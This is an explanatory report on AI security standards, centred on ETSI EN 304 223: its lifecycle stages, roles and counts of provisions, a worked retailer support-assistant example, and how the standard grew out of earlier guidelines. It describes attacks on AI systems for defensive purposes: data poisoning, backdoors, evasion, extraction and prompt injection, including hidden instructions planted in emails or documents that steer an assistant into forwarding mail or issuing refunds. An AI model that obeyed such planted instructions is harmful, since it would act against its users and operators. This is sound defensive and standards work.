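# Security standards for AI systems: how requirements are set for each lifecycle stage, what they omit, and whether they reduce incidents

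## What an AI security standard is and how it is meant to work

An AI security standard sets out what organisations should do to protect AI systems from attackers. An AI system here means a model together with the data, software, prompts and connections through which people use it. Governments and standards bodies have written a number of these standards since 2023, and many group their requirements by stage of the system's life, from design to disposal. The main European example is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), usually called EN 304 223. A published standard reduces incidents only if several later steps succeed, and any of them can fail.

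### What there is to attack

Much of an AI system consists of ordinary servers, user accounts, networks and code. Conventional cybersecurity has its own standards for protecting these, and an attacker with a stolen password to an AI company's servers needs no knowledge of machine learning. AI adds other assets to protect. The training data shape what the model learns. The model weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, hold the result, so anyone who copies them has in effect copied the model. Prompts steer the model in use, especially the system prompt, a standing set of instructions that usually comes before the user's input. Connections to mailboxes, databases, web browsers and other tools let the model read outside material and act on it.

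Security specialists sort the possible harm to an asset under three properties, which ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025) defines. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can access information. Integrity means that the information and the methods of processing it are accurate and complete. Availability means that authorised users can reach the system when they need it. A security incident is an event that compromises at least one of these properties.

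*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), catalogues the research on attacks specific to AI. Data poisoning changes a model's behaviour by planting malicious material in the data it learns from. Around 2016, for example, attackers sent Google's Gmail service millions of emails to try to retrain its spam filter to let later malicious mail through. Model poisoning tampers with the model itself. A dishonest supplier might deliver an image classifier that works normally unless a picture contains a small white square. Evasion alters the input to a model in use, without changing the model. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man wore wigs to get fake driving licences past face-recognition checks run by the company ID.me, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment-benefit fraud.

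In a prompt injection, an attacker writes instructions that a model follows. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the text it processes through the same channel and can't reliably tell them apart. The injection is direct when the attacker types the instructions and indirect when they are in content the model processes. For example, an email might contain a hidden instruction for the recipient's AI assistant to forward other messages to the attacker. Extraction means querying a model until its answers reveal its inner workings or its training data. If a hospital trains a model on patients with a rare disease, anyone who can show that a particular person's record was in the training set learns that person's diagnosis. Attackers often extract a copy of a model to prepare for another attack, because they can use a good copy to work out in private which inputs will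 fool the original.

Sources define these terms differently, so comparing what two standards cover requires checking their definitions first. EN 304 223 limits data poisoning to training datasets. CEN/CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), a draft European standard, also applies the term to data that the model looks up while in use. A malicious file added to a company's document search therefore counts as data poisoning under the draft, while Vassilev and colleagues list it as a technique of indirect prompt injection.

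### Who writes standards, and what force they have

ETSI began in telecommunications and publishes about 2,500 documents a year. Its European counterparts are CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries. Their joint committee on AI wrote the 2026 draft. ISO and IEC do the same work worldwide, also through committees of experts sent by national bodies. NIST, by contrast, is an agency of the US Department of Commerce and issues guidance in its own name.

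All of these standards use "shall" for a requirement, which an organisation has to meet to conform, and "should" for a recommendation, which it can leave out. Both are called provisions. Under EN 304 223, for example, developers shall document where their public training data came from, and the documentation should include details such as the web address and the date. A developer who records the origin only in general terms, without web addresses, has not followed the recommendation but can still conform.

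Standards writers also distinguish normative text, which a reader must follow to comply, from informative text, which explains. ETSI allows requirements only in normative types of document and keeps "shall" out of its reports and guides. Among the normative types, a Technical Specification needs approval only from the committee that wrote it, according to *Writing World Class Standards*, ETSI's handbook for its drafting committees. A European Standard needs approval from the national standards organisations, which then adopt it as a national standard.

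None of this makes a standard compulsory. The EU regulation on standardisation, which the handbook quotes, defines a standard as a specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". The documents around it differ mainly in who stands behind them:

| Type of document | Where it comes from | What follows from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | An agency or expert group publishes advice | Nothing directly. NIST notes that its guidance is voluntary and lacks the force of law |
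| Voluntary code | Governments set out conduct and invite firms to follow it, as the G7 did for developers of advanced AI in 2023 | Possible embarrassment, mostly for firms that had signed up |
| Formal standard | A recognised standards body adopts it by consensus under fixed procedures | The organisation cannot claim to conform |
| Law | A legislature enacts it | Penalties, or exclusion from a market |

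In practice, a standard can have legal effects. A buyer can write one into a contract, which then legally obliges the supplier to comply. A regulator can use one to decide which products may enter a market. The European Union also has harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests in support of a particular law. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, following it creates a legal presumption of compliance with the parts of the law it covers. CEN and CENELEC are preparing their draft for this role under the EU AI Act. Outside such arrangements, conforming to a standard gives no legal protection, as BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 22989:2022* (2022), the British edition of an international AI standard, states on its opening pages.

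### The life of an AI system in stages

The international standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines terms that other standards use. It defines a life cycle as the evolution of a system from conception through retirement and divides an AI system's life cycle into eight stages.

| Stage in ISO/IEC 22989 | What happens, in outline |
|---|---|
| Inception | An organisation decides what the system is for and whether to build it |
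| Design and development | Engineers gather data, choose a design and train the model |
| Verification and validation | Testers check that the system meets its specification and suits its purpose |
| Deployment | The operator installs the system where people will use it |
| Operation and monitoring | The system runs, and staff watch how it behaves |
| Continuous validation | Staff keep testing a system that goes on learning in use |
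| Re-evaluation | The organisation asks whether the system still meets its aims |
| Retirement | The operator shuts the system down and disposes of its parts |

Dividing the lifecycle into eight stages is a convention. EN 304 223 has five stages, and the Australian government's *AI system lifecycle* has three (discover, operate and retire). ETSI's problem statement has nine because it divides data handling and model development into more stages. The lifecycle approach predates AI standards. ISO/IEC's *AI system life cycle processes* (2023) builds on two older standards for systems and software engineering and adds the processes that AI requires.

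The case for organising security by lifecycle stage is that different attacks enter at different stages, when different people can stop them. ETSI identified which properties AI-specific problems put at risk at each stage of the machine-learning lifecycle. Integrity is at risk when engineers collect and prepare data, while confidentiality, integrity and availability are all at risk during training and deployment. For model design and software building, ETSI found only problems common to all software. A measure applied at the wrong stage can also come too late; for example, screening the data does little good after the model has learned from them.

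Real systems do not always go through the lifecycle stages in order. Microsoft's chatbot Tay kept learning from Twitter users after its release in 2016, and in less than 24 hours they had poisoned its training data so badly that Microsoft took it down. A standard that requires data checks only during development would not have covered this attack, because it happened during operation.

### From the text to fewer incidents

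For a standard to reduce security incidents, four things have to hold:

1. The text asks for the right measures.
2. Organisations carry them out.
3. The measures work against real attackers.
4. Incidents fall as a result.

A standard's effect on incidents depends on how many attacks it covers, how many organisations follow it and how well its measures work. These factors multiply, so moderate shortfalls in each can leave a small overall effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that a standard covers 80 per cent of the attacks organisations face, half the organisations follow it, and its measures stop half the attacks they address. Incidents then fall by 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20 per cent. The true effect would probably be smaller, because attackers can switch to a method the standard omits or a firm that ignores it, and some organisations would have taken the same measures without any standard.

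Reviewers can judge whether a standard requires the right measures mostly by studying its text. They can compare the provisions with known attacks, audit them line by line, or ask experts what is missing. This evidence is the easiest to collect, but it doesn't show what companies actually do, and it goes out of date. ETSI advises its committees that a standard written too early soon falls behind a fast-moving technology, while one written too late loses out to competing standards already in use. AI security standards are at greater risk than most of being written too early and falling behind.

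Evidence that organisations carry out the measures comes from conformity assessments, which determine whether a system or organisation meets a standard, and from reports on how particular firms implemented them. ETSI wants every requirement to be testable, with an obvious way to demonstrate compliance. Some security requirements are easy to test, such as keeping training-data records, which an auditor can ask to see. Confirming that a model will withstand an attack is much harder, so an assessment can easily end up checking paperwork rather than security.

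Testability differs from what ETSI calls validation, which is confirming that the requirements, once met, achieve their purpose. The handbook's validation methods include peer review and interoperability events, where manufacturers bring their equipment together to see whether it connects. Such events suit telecommunications because all parties want the connection to work. Security measures have to withstand attackers, so the nearest equivalent is an experiment in which researchers attack the protected system.

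Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs cryptographers aim for, so defenders adopt measures because they seem to work. Many of these measures looked strong in the papers that proposed them but failed against attacks their inventors had not tried. One group of researchers got round 13 published defences by tailoring an attack to each one. CEN and CENELEC state in their draft standard that the measures' effectiveness depends on how and where organisations implement them, and that the standard does not guarantee protection against every attack.

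But the attackers most companies face are not researchers. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The study identified 100 pages that attackers had doctored to fool the detector. They had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used the mathematical optimisation common in research papers. A measure that a specialist can break in a laboratory may still stop many real attacks, and laboratory results alone cannot show how many.

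Checking the last condition, that incidents fall, requires counting incidents, and the count depends heavily on how an incident is defined. ID.me detected more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020. The number that succeeded, which is what matters to the victims, is a separate figure. CEN/CENELEC define an incident broadly enough to include events that could have compromised a system, which would cover many of the failed attempts. The count can also rise while protection improves, because more organisations are using AI. ETSI acknowledges in EN 304 223 that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after organisations have applied the measures, so the count should not be expected to reach zero.

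Incident records can show which attacks do damage, and therefore whether a standard addresses them. But showing that the standard reduced incidents requires comparing organisations that follow it with similar ones that do not, preferably over several years. EN 304 223 has existed only since December 2025, so for now such comparisons have to use older standards in conventional cybersecurity, where the measures are more mature but the attacks are different.

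## The European baseline standard, stage by stage

ETSI adopted EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025. All of its requirements are on six of its 16 pages. ETSI had published an earlier version in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. The standard builds on a UK government code of practice and on guidelines from British and American cybersecurity agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

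National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish the ETSI standard as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standard. Estonia's edition has been valid since 31 December 2025. The Estonian catalogue lists no EU directive or regulation for it, which suggests that it isn't a harmonised standard.

### Scope and roles

The standard covers AI models and systems intended for deployment, including generative AI. ETSI did not design it for academics who build systems only for research. The minimum requirements are the same for every system in scope, whether it recommends shoes or screens bank transactions.

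ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) explains the threat behind each provision and gives examples of how to meet it. ETSI wrote the guide for the April 2025 version of the standard, whose wording differs slightly. The guide excludes misuse, such as using a chatbot to produce misinformation, although some of its measures also help against it. ETSI (2026) has announced a separate report, TR 104 159, on deepfakes, misinformation, copyright and other problems of generative AI.

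The standard divides the AI supply chain into five stakeholder groups:

- Developers create or adapt a model or system.
- System operators deploy it in their infrastructure or maintain it.
- Data custodians control who may use the data, look after its integrity and set the policies for it.
- End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system.
- Affected entities are people and technologies that do not necessarily interact with the system. ETSI defines them as "not directly affected" by it, which presumably means that it affects them indirectly.

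These roles describe activities, so one company can hold several. A bank that trains and runs a fraud-detection model is both a developer and a system operator. If it also governs the transaction records, it is a data custodian too.

Every principle except Principle 10 states which groups it primarily applies to, but these lists are only a rough guide to who has duties. Principle 7 lists data custodians but its provisions give them no task, and Principle 2 gives them a task without listing them. Ten provisions in the document mention data custodians, and five of those place a duty on them. Affected entities have no duties. End-users have only the duty to protect sensitive data, a duty they share with developers, operators and data custodians.

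### How the provisions nest, and how many there are

The document has four levels: stage, principle, provision and sub-provision, and each provision's number shows where it falls in them. For example, 5.2.4-2.1 is the recommendation that developers record web addresses and dates for public training data. The 5.2 is the development stage, and 5.2.4 is the fourth principle in that stage, or Principle 8 of 13 overall. The 2 after the hyphen is the second provision under that principle, and the final 1 is its first sub-provision.

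Each principle is a heading, such as "Secure the infrastructure", so compliance depends on the provisions under it. Sub-provisions mostly add detail to the provision above them, but 14 of the 21 contain a "shall" and so are binding in their own right.

The standard has 72 provisions, counting each separately numbered provision and sub-provision once. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* gave the same total for TS 104 223. Forty-nine of the standard's provisions contain at least one "shall", and the other 23 contain only "should".

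| Stage | Principle | Provisions | With a "shall" | Only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design (26) | 1. Awareness of threats | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| | 2. Designing for security | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| | 3. Threats and risk management | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| | 4. Human responsibility | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Development (31) | 5. Assets | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| | 6. Infrastructure | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| | 7. Supply chain | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| | 8. Documentation | 6 | 3 | 3 |
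| | 9. Testing and evaluation | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment (5) | 10. Communication with users | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance (8) | 11. Updates | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| | 12. Monitoring | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| End of life (2) | 13. Disposal | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 72 | 49 | 23 |

Four of the 49 contain both a requirement and a recommendation. Provision 5.1.2-7, for example, requires due diligence on an outside provider but only recommends ensuring that the provider follows the standard. A single numbered provision can also contain several duties, so a count of separate duties would be higher than 72.

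An organisation may not have to meet all 49 requirements. Eleven begin with "If" or "Where" and apply only when the stated condition holds. Others depend on judgement. For example, developers must put "proportionate" protections on confidential training data, and organisations must review their security training "regularly". In ETSI's guide, "regularly" can mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk.

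Design and development account for 57 of the 72 provisions, partly because ETSI placed Principle 9, which includes pre-deployment testing, under development. A note under Principle 10 says organisations should consider such testing at deployment as well, and the guide calls Principle 9 "very important" for deployment. Moving all of Principle 9 to deployment would leave 25 provisions under development and 11 under deployment. Moving only the provision on pre-deployment testing and its sub-provision would leave 29 and 7.

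The standard also places the requirements to prepare for disasters and to warn end-users before a model update under the development stage, although operators have to meet them while the system is running. The stage headings therefore don't reliably show when a requirement has to be met.

### Design: Principles 1 to 4

Staff who can spot a phishing email may not know about data poisoning or prompt injection. Principle 1 requires organisations to add AI to their security training, fit the training to each person's role and require all staff to keep up with new AI threats. They must also train developers in secure coding for AI. They should share updates on threats through several channels, such as bulletins and newsletters. ETSI's guide offers small firms a cheap option, which is to log important developments and discuss them in knowledge-sharing sessions.

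Principle 2 is the longest, and most of it applies to developers and system operators. Before they decide to create an AI system, they must write down the need it would meet, the security risks and their plans for reducing them. They may decide against a large model as a result. According to the guide, a simpler, task-specific algorithm may be more appropriate for basic summarising or for judging the mood of a text.

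If they go ahead, they must design the system to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures. They must also assess the risks of outside components and providers. Developers must keep an audit trail covering models, datasets and prompts, because investigators can't otherwise trace an unauthorised change. Data custodians must ensure that the system's intended use suits the sensitivity of the data it was trained on, since a model can expose that data to its users. If the custodian is part of the developer's organisation, the developer must include them in discussions of what data the system needs.

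Principle 2 also requires that an AI system connected to other systems have only the permissions it needs in them, and that someone assess the risk of granting those permissions. According to the guide, nobody can fully predict what such a system will do, and an attacker may be able to manipulate it.

Under Principle 3, developers and system operators must analyse the threats to their system (threat modelling). Traditional threat models can miss attacks on what an AI model has learned, so ETSI recommends that the analysis address data poisoning, model inversion (inferring sensitive information about the training data from the model's outputs) and membership inference (finding out whether a particular record was in the training data). Organisations must repeat the analysis when they add or change a setting. Developers must also manage the risk from abilities the system does not need. For example,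 a text-only chatbot may run on a model that also accepts images, which gives attackers a second type of input to exploit.

Operators then choose measures based on cost and their own risk tolerance, so two operators can respond differently to the same threat and both conform. In one of the guide's examples, indirect prompt injection is a high risk for a recruitment chatbot but a low risk for one that summarises internal documents. When developers cannot remove a threat, they must tell operators, who must tell end-users.

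Principle 4 addresses the difficulty of taking responsibility for the output of a model that is hard to interpret. Four of its five provisions are recommendations to developers, and some also apply to operators. Systems should allow human oversight and produce outputs that people can easily assess. Developers should check that they have built in the measures a data custodian specified, and end-users should know which uses are prohibited.

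The one requirement applies where an organisation relies on human oversight to reduce a risk. Developers or operators must then design, verify and maintain technical measures that make the oversight work. An "approve" button does little to reduce the risk if reviewers press it out of habit. The guide recommends testing how accurately reviewers decide and designing the screen to encourage proper assessment.

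### Development: Principles 5 to 9

An AI system has more parts to keep track of than ordinary software, including datasets, model versions and prompts. Under Principle 5, developers, system operators and data custodians must keep an inventory of these assets and their connections, track versions and protect sensitive data. Operators must also adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI, and should be able to restore a known good state. This can be harder than restoring an ordinary server because, if attackers poisoned the training data before the first backup, every saved copy of the model may carry the flaw. According to ETSI's guide, the organisation may then have to train a new model.

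The same three groups must check and clean data and inputs, and do so again when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. The standard lists this requirement under the development stage, but it would also apply to a chatbot like Tay that keeps learning while in use.

Much of Principle 6 is conventional cybersecurity. Developers and operators must review who has access to what, publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and prepare and test plans for incidents and recovery. Their contracts with cloud providers should support this work.

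Two requirements for developers are more specific to AI. A developer that offers outside customers an application programming interface (API), which lets their software query the model, must apply measures against attacks that come through it. ETSI's example is a limit on the rate of queries, which slows down an attacker trying to copy the model from its answers. Developers must also have separate environments for building and tuning models, and training data that isn't public must stay inside the training and development environments.

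An outside supplier may have tampered with the model it delivers. Under Principle 7, developers and operators must follow secure supply-chain processes and re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. Operators must also tell end-users before updating a model, because a new version can change features they rely on.

The standard allows poorly documented models, but an operator that chooses one must justify the choice in writing and share the document with end-users. The operator and developer must also assess the risk and take measures to reduce it. In one of the guide's scenarios, a fraud-detection company finds an undocumented model on a public website that raises fewer false alarms than any rival. The company records its reasons for choosing the model, scans it, attacks it in tests, and tries it on low-risk cases before relying on it.

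Principle 8 applies to developers and makes later investigation possible. Developers usually discover poisoned data only after training, if they discover it at all, so they need records to work out whether a reported attack reached their model. They must also document the system's design and their plans for maintaining it. The documentation should cover limitations, guardrails and likely failures. Developers who share model components must publish cryptographic hashes for those components. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, so a recipient who calculates a different code knows the file has changed.

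The standard also recommends that developers log changes to system prompts, because editing a sentence in a prompt can change how the system behaves. Yet Principle 2 requires an audit trail that includes prompt management. A developer with no record of prompt changes could therefore cite the recommendation to dispute an assessor's finding based on Principle 2.

Principle 9 requires developers to security-test everything they release to operators or end-users, and operators to test the system with the developers' support before deployment. The operator's test matters because the operator may add data and connections that the developer never saw.

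The other four provisions are recommendations. Developers and operators should use independent testers with relevant skills, and developers should share test results with operators. Developers should also check that a model's outputs do not let people reconstruct the model or its training data, or give users unintended influence over the system. These last two checks, which address extraction and prompt injection, are the most AI-specific provisions in the principle, but they are optional.

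### Deployment, maintenance and end of life: Principles 10 to 13

Users may not know that an AI system's owner can train a model on their conversations, or that the system can confidently give wrong answers. Under Principle 10, operators must tell end-users how their data will be used, stored and accessed. They must also explain the system's proper use, limitations and possible failures, and inform end-users of security-relevant updates. An outside developer must give the operator the information needed to do this. Developers and operators should help end-users and affected entities during and after a security incident, following a process agreed in contracts with end-users.

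Principle 11 requires developers to provide security updates where possible and to notify operators, who must pass the updates on to end-users. Where an update is impossible, the developer must have another way to reduce the risk. The standard sets no deadlines, but one scenario in ETSI's guide allows 48 hours to patch a critical vulnerability, 14 days for a moderate one and 30 days for a minor one.

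A new version of a model may also be vulnerable to attacks that the old version resisted. Developers should therefore treat a major update as a new model and repeat the security tests. They should help operators prepare for model changes, for example by giving them early access to the new version.

Principle 12 covers monitoring, because attacks and gradual changes in the data may show up only in how a system behaves. Operators must log system and user actions, and should analyse the logs for anomalies. Operators and developers should both watch for changes in performance and, where this would help, monitor the model's internal states. In the guide's fraud-detection scenario, for example, the company tracks how much weight its model gives to a customer's location, because a sudden drop could mean that fraudsters have changed their methods or tampered with the system.

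Both provisions of Principle 13 are requirements. When developers or operators shut down a model or system, they must involve the data custodians and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. When they transfer or share ownership of a model or training data, they must involve the custodians and "securely dispose of these assets", which presumably refers to the copies left behind. ETSI is concerned that security problems can pass from one AI system to another.

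### A retailer's support assistant

Suppose a retailer builds a customer-support assistant on a language model that another company offers through an API. The assistant looks up answers in the retailer's documents, checks orders and can issue refunds. ETSI's guide describes a similar scenario, in which a small shop's chatbot recommends products and tracks orders. The ability to issue refunds adds risk, because an attacker who can steer the assistant can take money.

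The model company is a developer. The retailer is also a developer, because it has built a system around the model, and it is the system operator as well. The team that governs the retailer's documents and customer records is a data custodian, and the model company will have its own custodian for the training data. Customers and the support staff who work with the assistant are end-users.

The table lists some of the main requirements and, for each one, a record that could show whether a company has met it. Many of the records come from the guide, which is advisory and does not cover verification. ETSI covers assessment in a separate specification, TS 104 216.

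| Stage in the standard | Requirement | Who owes it | Record an assessor could ask to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Minimum permissions (5.1.2-6) | Retailer | A list of the systems the assistant can reach, its permissions in each and the risk assessment |
| Design | Due diligence on the provider (5.1.2-7) | Retailer | The model company's evidence and the retailer's assessment of it |
| Design | Threat analysis (5.1.3-1) | Retailer and model company, each for its own system | A threat model; the retailer's would cover instructions hidden in documents |
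| Design | Working human oversight (5.1.4-3) | Retailer | The rule for approving refunds and test results for the approval screen |
| Development | Asset inventory (5.2.1-1) | Retailer, including its data custodian | An inventory of prompts, documents, software and connections |
| Development | Checks on data and inputs (5.2.1-4.1) | Retailer, including its data custodian | Test results for the checks on documents and customer messages |
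| Development | Protection of the API (5.2.2-2) | Model company | Rate limits and logs of blocked queries |
| Development | Notice of model updates (5.2.3-4) | Retailer | The dated notice to customers |
| Development | Origin of public training data (5.2.4-2) | Model company | A register of sources and how the model uses them |
| Development | Pre-deployment testing (5.2.5-2) | Retailer, with the model company's support | A dated test report |
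| Deployment | Information on data use (5.3.1-1) | Retailer, with information from the model company | The notice that customers see |
| Maintenance | Security updates (5.4.1-1) | Model company for the model, retailer for the assistant | Update notices and installation dates |
| Maintenance | Logging (5.4.2-1) | Retailer | Logs of sessions, retrieved documents and refunds |
| End of life | Secure deletion (5.5.1-2) | Retailer, involving its data custodian | A deletion record that the custodian has signed |

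At the design stage, the biggest decision is which refunds the assistant can issue. The retailer could let it refund any order, or limit it to refunds of up to €50 on the logged-in customer's own orders and send larger ones to a member of staff. If the assistant can do its job with the narrower permission, the retailer must choose it.

The guide suggests listing every connection and asking a security specialist what harm the assistant could do with it, including by using its tools in the wrong order. For example, the assistant might pay a refund before the warehouse has confirmed the return. An assessor can compare the retailer's list with the settings in the payment system, which gives stronger evidence than the list alone.

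The retailer has staff decide on large refunds, so it relies on human oversight to reduce a risk, and the requirement in Principle 4 applies. The retailer must build and check measures that help staff decide, such as a screen showing the order, the customer's reason and the documents the assistant used. If the assistant issued every refund alone, Principle 4 would only recommend human oversight, though the threat analysis might still lead the retailer to add it.

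During development, the retailer needs to protect the document store, because someone with access could add a file containing a hidden instruction to approve any refund request that mentions a certain code. This attack falls outside ETSI's definition of data poisoning, but the requirement to check data and inputs still applies. The retailer can restrict who may add documents, keep earlier versions and log the identifier of each document the assistant retrieves. Before launch, its testers can plant a file like this and check whether the assistant pays the refund.

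Only the model company can show where the training data came from, so the retailer cannot supply that evidence itself. The standard requires the retailer to carry out due diligence on the model company, but only recommends ensuring that the company follows the standard. The retailer can therefore conform while using a model whose developer does not. The retailer also cannot use hashes to check the model, because it never receives the model's files.

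At deployment, the retailer has to tell customers where it stores their conversations, whether employees read them and whether anyone uses them to train a model. The model company must tell the retailer whether it trains on the conversations, because the retailer may not know. The retailer must also explain what the assistant does badly. For chatbots, the guide recommends warning users that complex or ambiguous questions can cause trouble and directing important cases to a person.

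Some months later, the model company releases a major new version. The standard requires the retailer to tell customers before it switches. It also recommends, but does not require, that the retailer repeat its security tests as the developer of the assistant, since the new version might follow a hidden instruction that the old one ignored.

The retailer must keep logs throughout. To protect privacy, the guide favours logging details such as times and session identifiers over full conversations, so an investigator might learn which document the assistant read before a suspicious refund but not what the customer typed. Analysing the logs is only a recommendation, so a retailer could record every fraudulent refund, fail to notice any of them, and still meet the logging requirement.

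Once the retailer discovers an attack, it can use the incident and recovery plans it had to prepare under Principle 6. For chatbots, the guide suggests measures such as isolating the malicious queries and temporarily switching off automated responses. The retailer could disable refunds and use scripted answers until it has fixed the problem. It would then have to tell customers about any security-relevant change to the assistant.

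When the retailer retires the assistant, its data custodian must take part in the deletion. The guide's list for a chatbot includes conversation logs, prompts, configurations and any fine-tuning data the retailer sent through the API. The custodian would need the model company to confirm that it has deleted its copy of the fine-tuning data. The retailer should also cancel the credentials that let the assistant issue refunds, because anyone who found them could still use them. Neither end-of-life provision mentions credentials, but "configuration details" is broad enough to include them.

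## From lists of threats to requirements for each stage

A hidden instruction in a document is probably the most serious AI-specific threat to the retailer's assistant. ETSI names this attack, indirect prompt injection, only once in EN 304 223, in the introduction. The provisions that help against it are in three different stages. Threat lists, an older type of document, are more useful for learning about a single attack because they describe attacks one at a time. ETSI and the British government drew on such lists when they wrote requirements for each stage. But two major documents from 2026 again start from attacks.

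### What the threat lists contain

ETSI's problem statement describes four types of attack: poisoning, evasion, backdoors and reverse engineering. It distinguishes poisoning, which requires the attacker to act only during training, from backdoors, where the attacker trains the model to react to a special pattern and must also show it that pattern once it is in use. ETSI also grades attackers by what they know, from those who see only the system's inputs and outputs to those who know its whole internal design.

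These distinctions help a tester plan an attack, but they don't require anyone to do anything. The problem statement is a technical report, so it can't use "shall" to set requirements, and ETSI assigns no roles in it. An engineer at the retailer could learn from it that attackers poison training data, but not whether she or the model company is responsible for preventing this.

The list is also dated. ETSI published it in January 2025 as an update of a 2020 document, and most of the research it cites is from 2020 or earlier. Prompt injection has no heading among the attack types, although British and American agencies had used it in 2023 as an example of an attack on language models.

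The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is more current and covers prompt injection, but ETSI's December 2025 standard cites the 2023 edition rather than the 2025 one.

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains a third list called ATLAS. It describes the tactics and techniques attackers use against machine learning, with case studies. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on conventional systems. A tactic is an attacker's goal at some point in the attack, such as getting access, and a technique is a way of achieving it. This makes it easier to follow an attack from beginning to end with ATLAS than with a list of separate attack types.

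### From advice to numbered requirements

The stage-based approach began as advice. In November 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with agencies from 16 other countries. Contributors included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The guidelines have 17 headings in four stages: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance.

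The NCSC and CISA guidelines describe a well-run organisation in the present tense and never use "shall". For example: "You are confident that the task at hand is most appropriately addressed using AI." An organisation can learn from such a statement, but an assessor would struggle to fail an organisation for not meeting it.

The guidelines are also vague about who should act. NCSC and CISA start with two parties, a provider who builds and runs the system and a user who gives it inputs. They concede that this model fits fewer and fewer cases, because providers increasingly build on other companies' models and data. They say that whoever provides a component should take responsibility for the security of users further down the chain, who usually can't see enough to judge the risks themselves. For the support assistant, this puts much of the burden on the model company. But the retailer is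 also a provider, and the guidelines don't divide the work between the two companies.

The UK government turned this advice into requirements. It consulted on a draft between May and August 2024 and received 123 responses, mostly from organisations, including industry associations. Between 83 and 90 per cent of respondents supported each of the draft's 12 principles. This is good evidence that respondents found the draft acceptable, but not that the measures work.

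The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* followed in January 2025, with 13 voluntary principles. It introduced most of what distinguishes EN 304 223 from the 2023 guidelines: the five stakeholder groups, the numbered provisions, the choice between "shall" and "should", and a separate stage for end of life. NCSC and CISA had mentioned decommissioning only in passing, in their advice on technical debt (engineering shortcuts that cause extra work later).

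The rules on what an AI system may do to other systems show how the text changed. In 2023, NCSC and CISA advised providers whose AI components trigger actions to apply "appropriate restrictions" to those actions, including fail-safes outside the AI if necessary. The Code turned this advice into the rule on minimum permissions that is now in EN 304 223. This rule is much easier to check, because an assessor can compare a list of permissions with a list of functions. But it omits fail-safes outside the AI, such as a daily limit on refunds that the payment system enforces whatever an AI assistant requests.

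The guidelines have a separate heading for monitoring inputs, which includes a suggestion to detect adversarial inputs explicitly. But the Code's two provisions on logs, which EN 304 223 kept, don't mention looking for malicious inputs. The advice to share lessons with other organisations also no longer has its own heading.

Some measures only moved to a different stage. The UK government put infrastructure security and incident plans under development, whereas NCSC and CISA had put them under deployment. The UK government acknowledges that international frameworks don't define the AI lifecycle consistently, and says it used five phases to help readers.

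From the start, the British plan was to take the text to ETSI. The UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), the web page that accompanied the Code, named the future specification, TS 104 223, and its guide. The government had commissioned the guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect who also co-leads a well-known threat list, the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. (OWASP is a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security.)

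ETSI (2025) published TS 104 223 less than three months after the Code and changed very little. EN 304 223 has the same 72 provisions and sub-provisions as the Code, with the same division between "shall" and "should". ETSI extended the definition of a system operator to cover maintenance and noted how its roles relate to those in the EU AI Act. It dropped a table of typical cases, in which the UK government had described firms that only sell other companies' models as probably out of scope. The puzzling definition of affected entities as people "not directly affected" comes from the Code.

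ETSI also added two cross-references that seem to be swapped. One points readers to the principle on supply chains for details on securing data. The other points them to the principle on infrastructure for open-source models, which that principle doesn't mention. Both cross-references are still in the European Standard. The slip is small, but it suggests that the text went through two rounds of standardisation without much rewriting.

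A larger problem was that ETSI listed 21 documents as normative references in the specification. They included MITRE ATLAS's mitigations, the OWASP AI Exchange (a collection of AI threats and measures), corporate frameworks from Google, Cisco and Amazon, and both a draft and the final version of the same NIST framework. It was unclear what a company had to do with them all. In EN 304 223, ETSI made all 21 informative, so an organisation can conform without consulting any of them.

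The text's status also changed in December 2025. National standards organisations had three months from September to consider it under ETSI's approval procedure, and Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* reports that they approved it.

| Document | Form | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC/CISA guidelines, November 2023 | 17 headings in four stages, written as advice | Lifecycle stages as the main structure |
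| UK Code, January 2025 | 13 principles and 72 provisions in five stages | Named roles, numbering, "shall" and "should", an end-of-life stage |
| TS 104 223, April 2025 | The same 72 provisions | Adoption by a standards body, links to roles in the AI Act |
| EN 304 223, December 2025 | The same 72 provisions | National approval and adoption, outside documents no longer normative |

This line of documents still uses the threat lists as sources. ETSI cites the OWASP AI Exchange under ten of the 13 principles, ATLAS's mitigations under five, and NIST's taxonomy under one, the principle on threats and risks. The references appear at the head of each principle, so readers can't tell which provision addresses which attack.

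### Standards that still start from attacks

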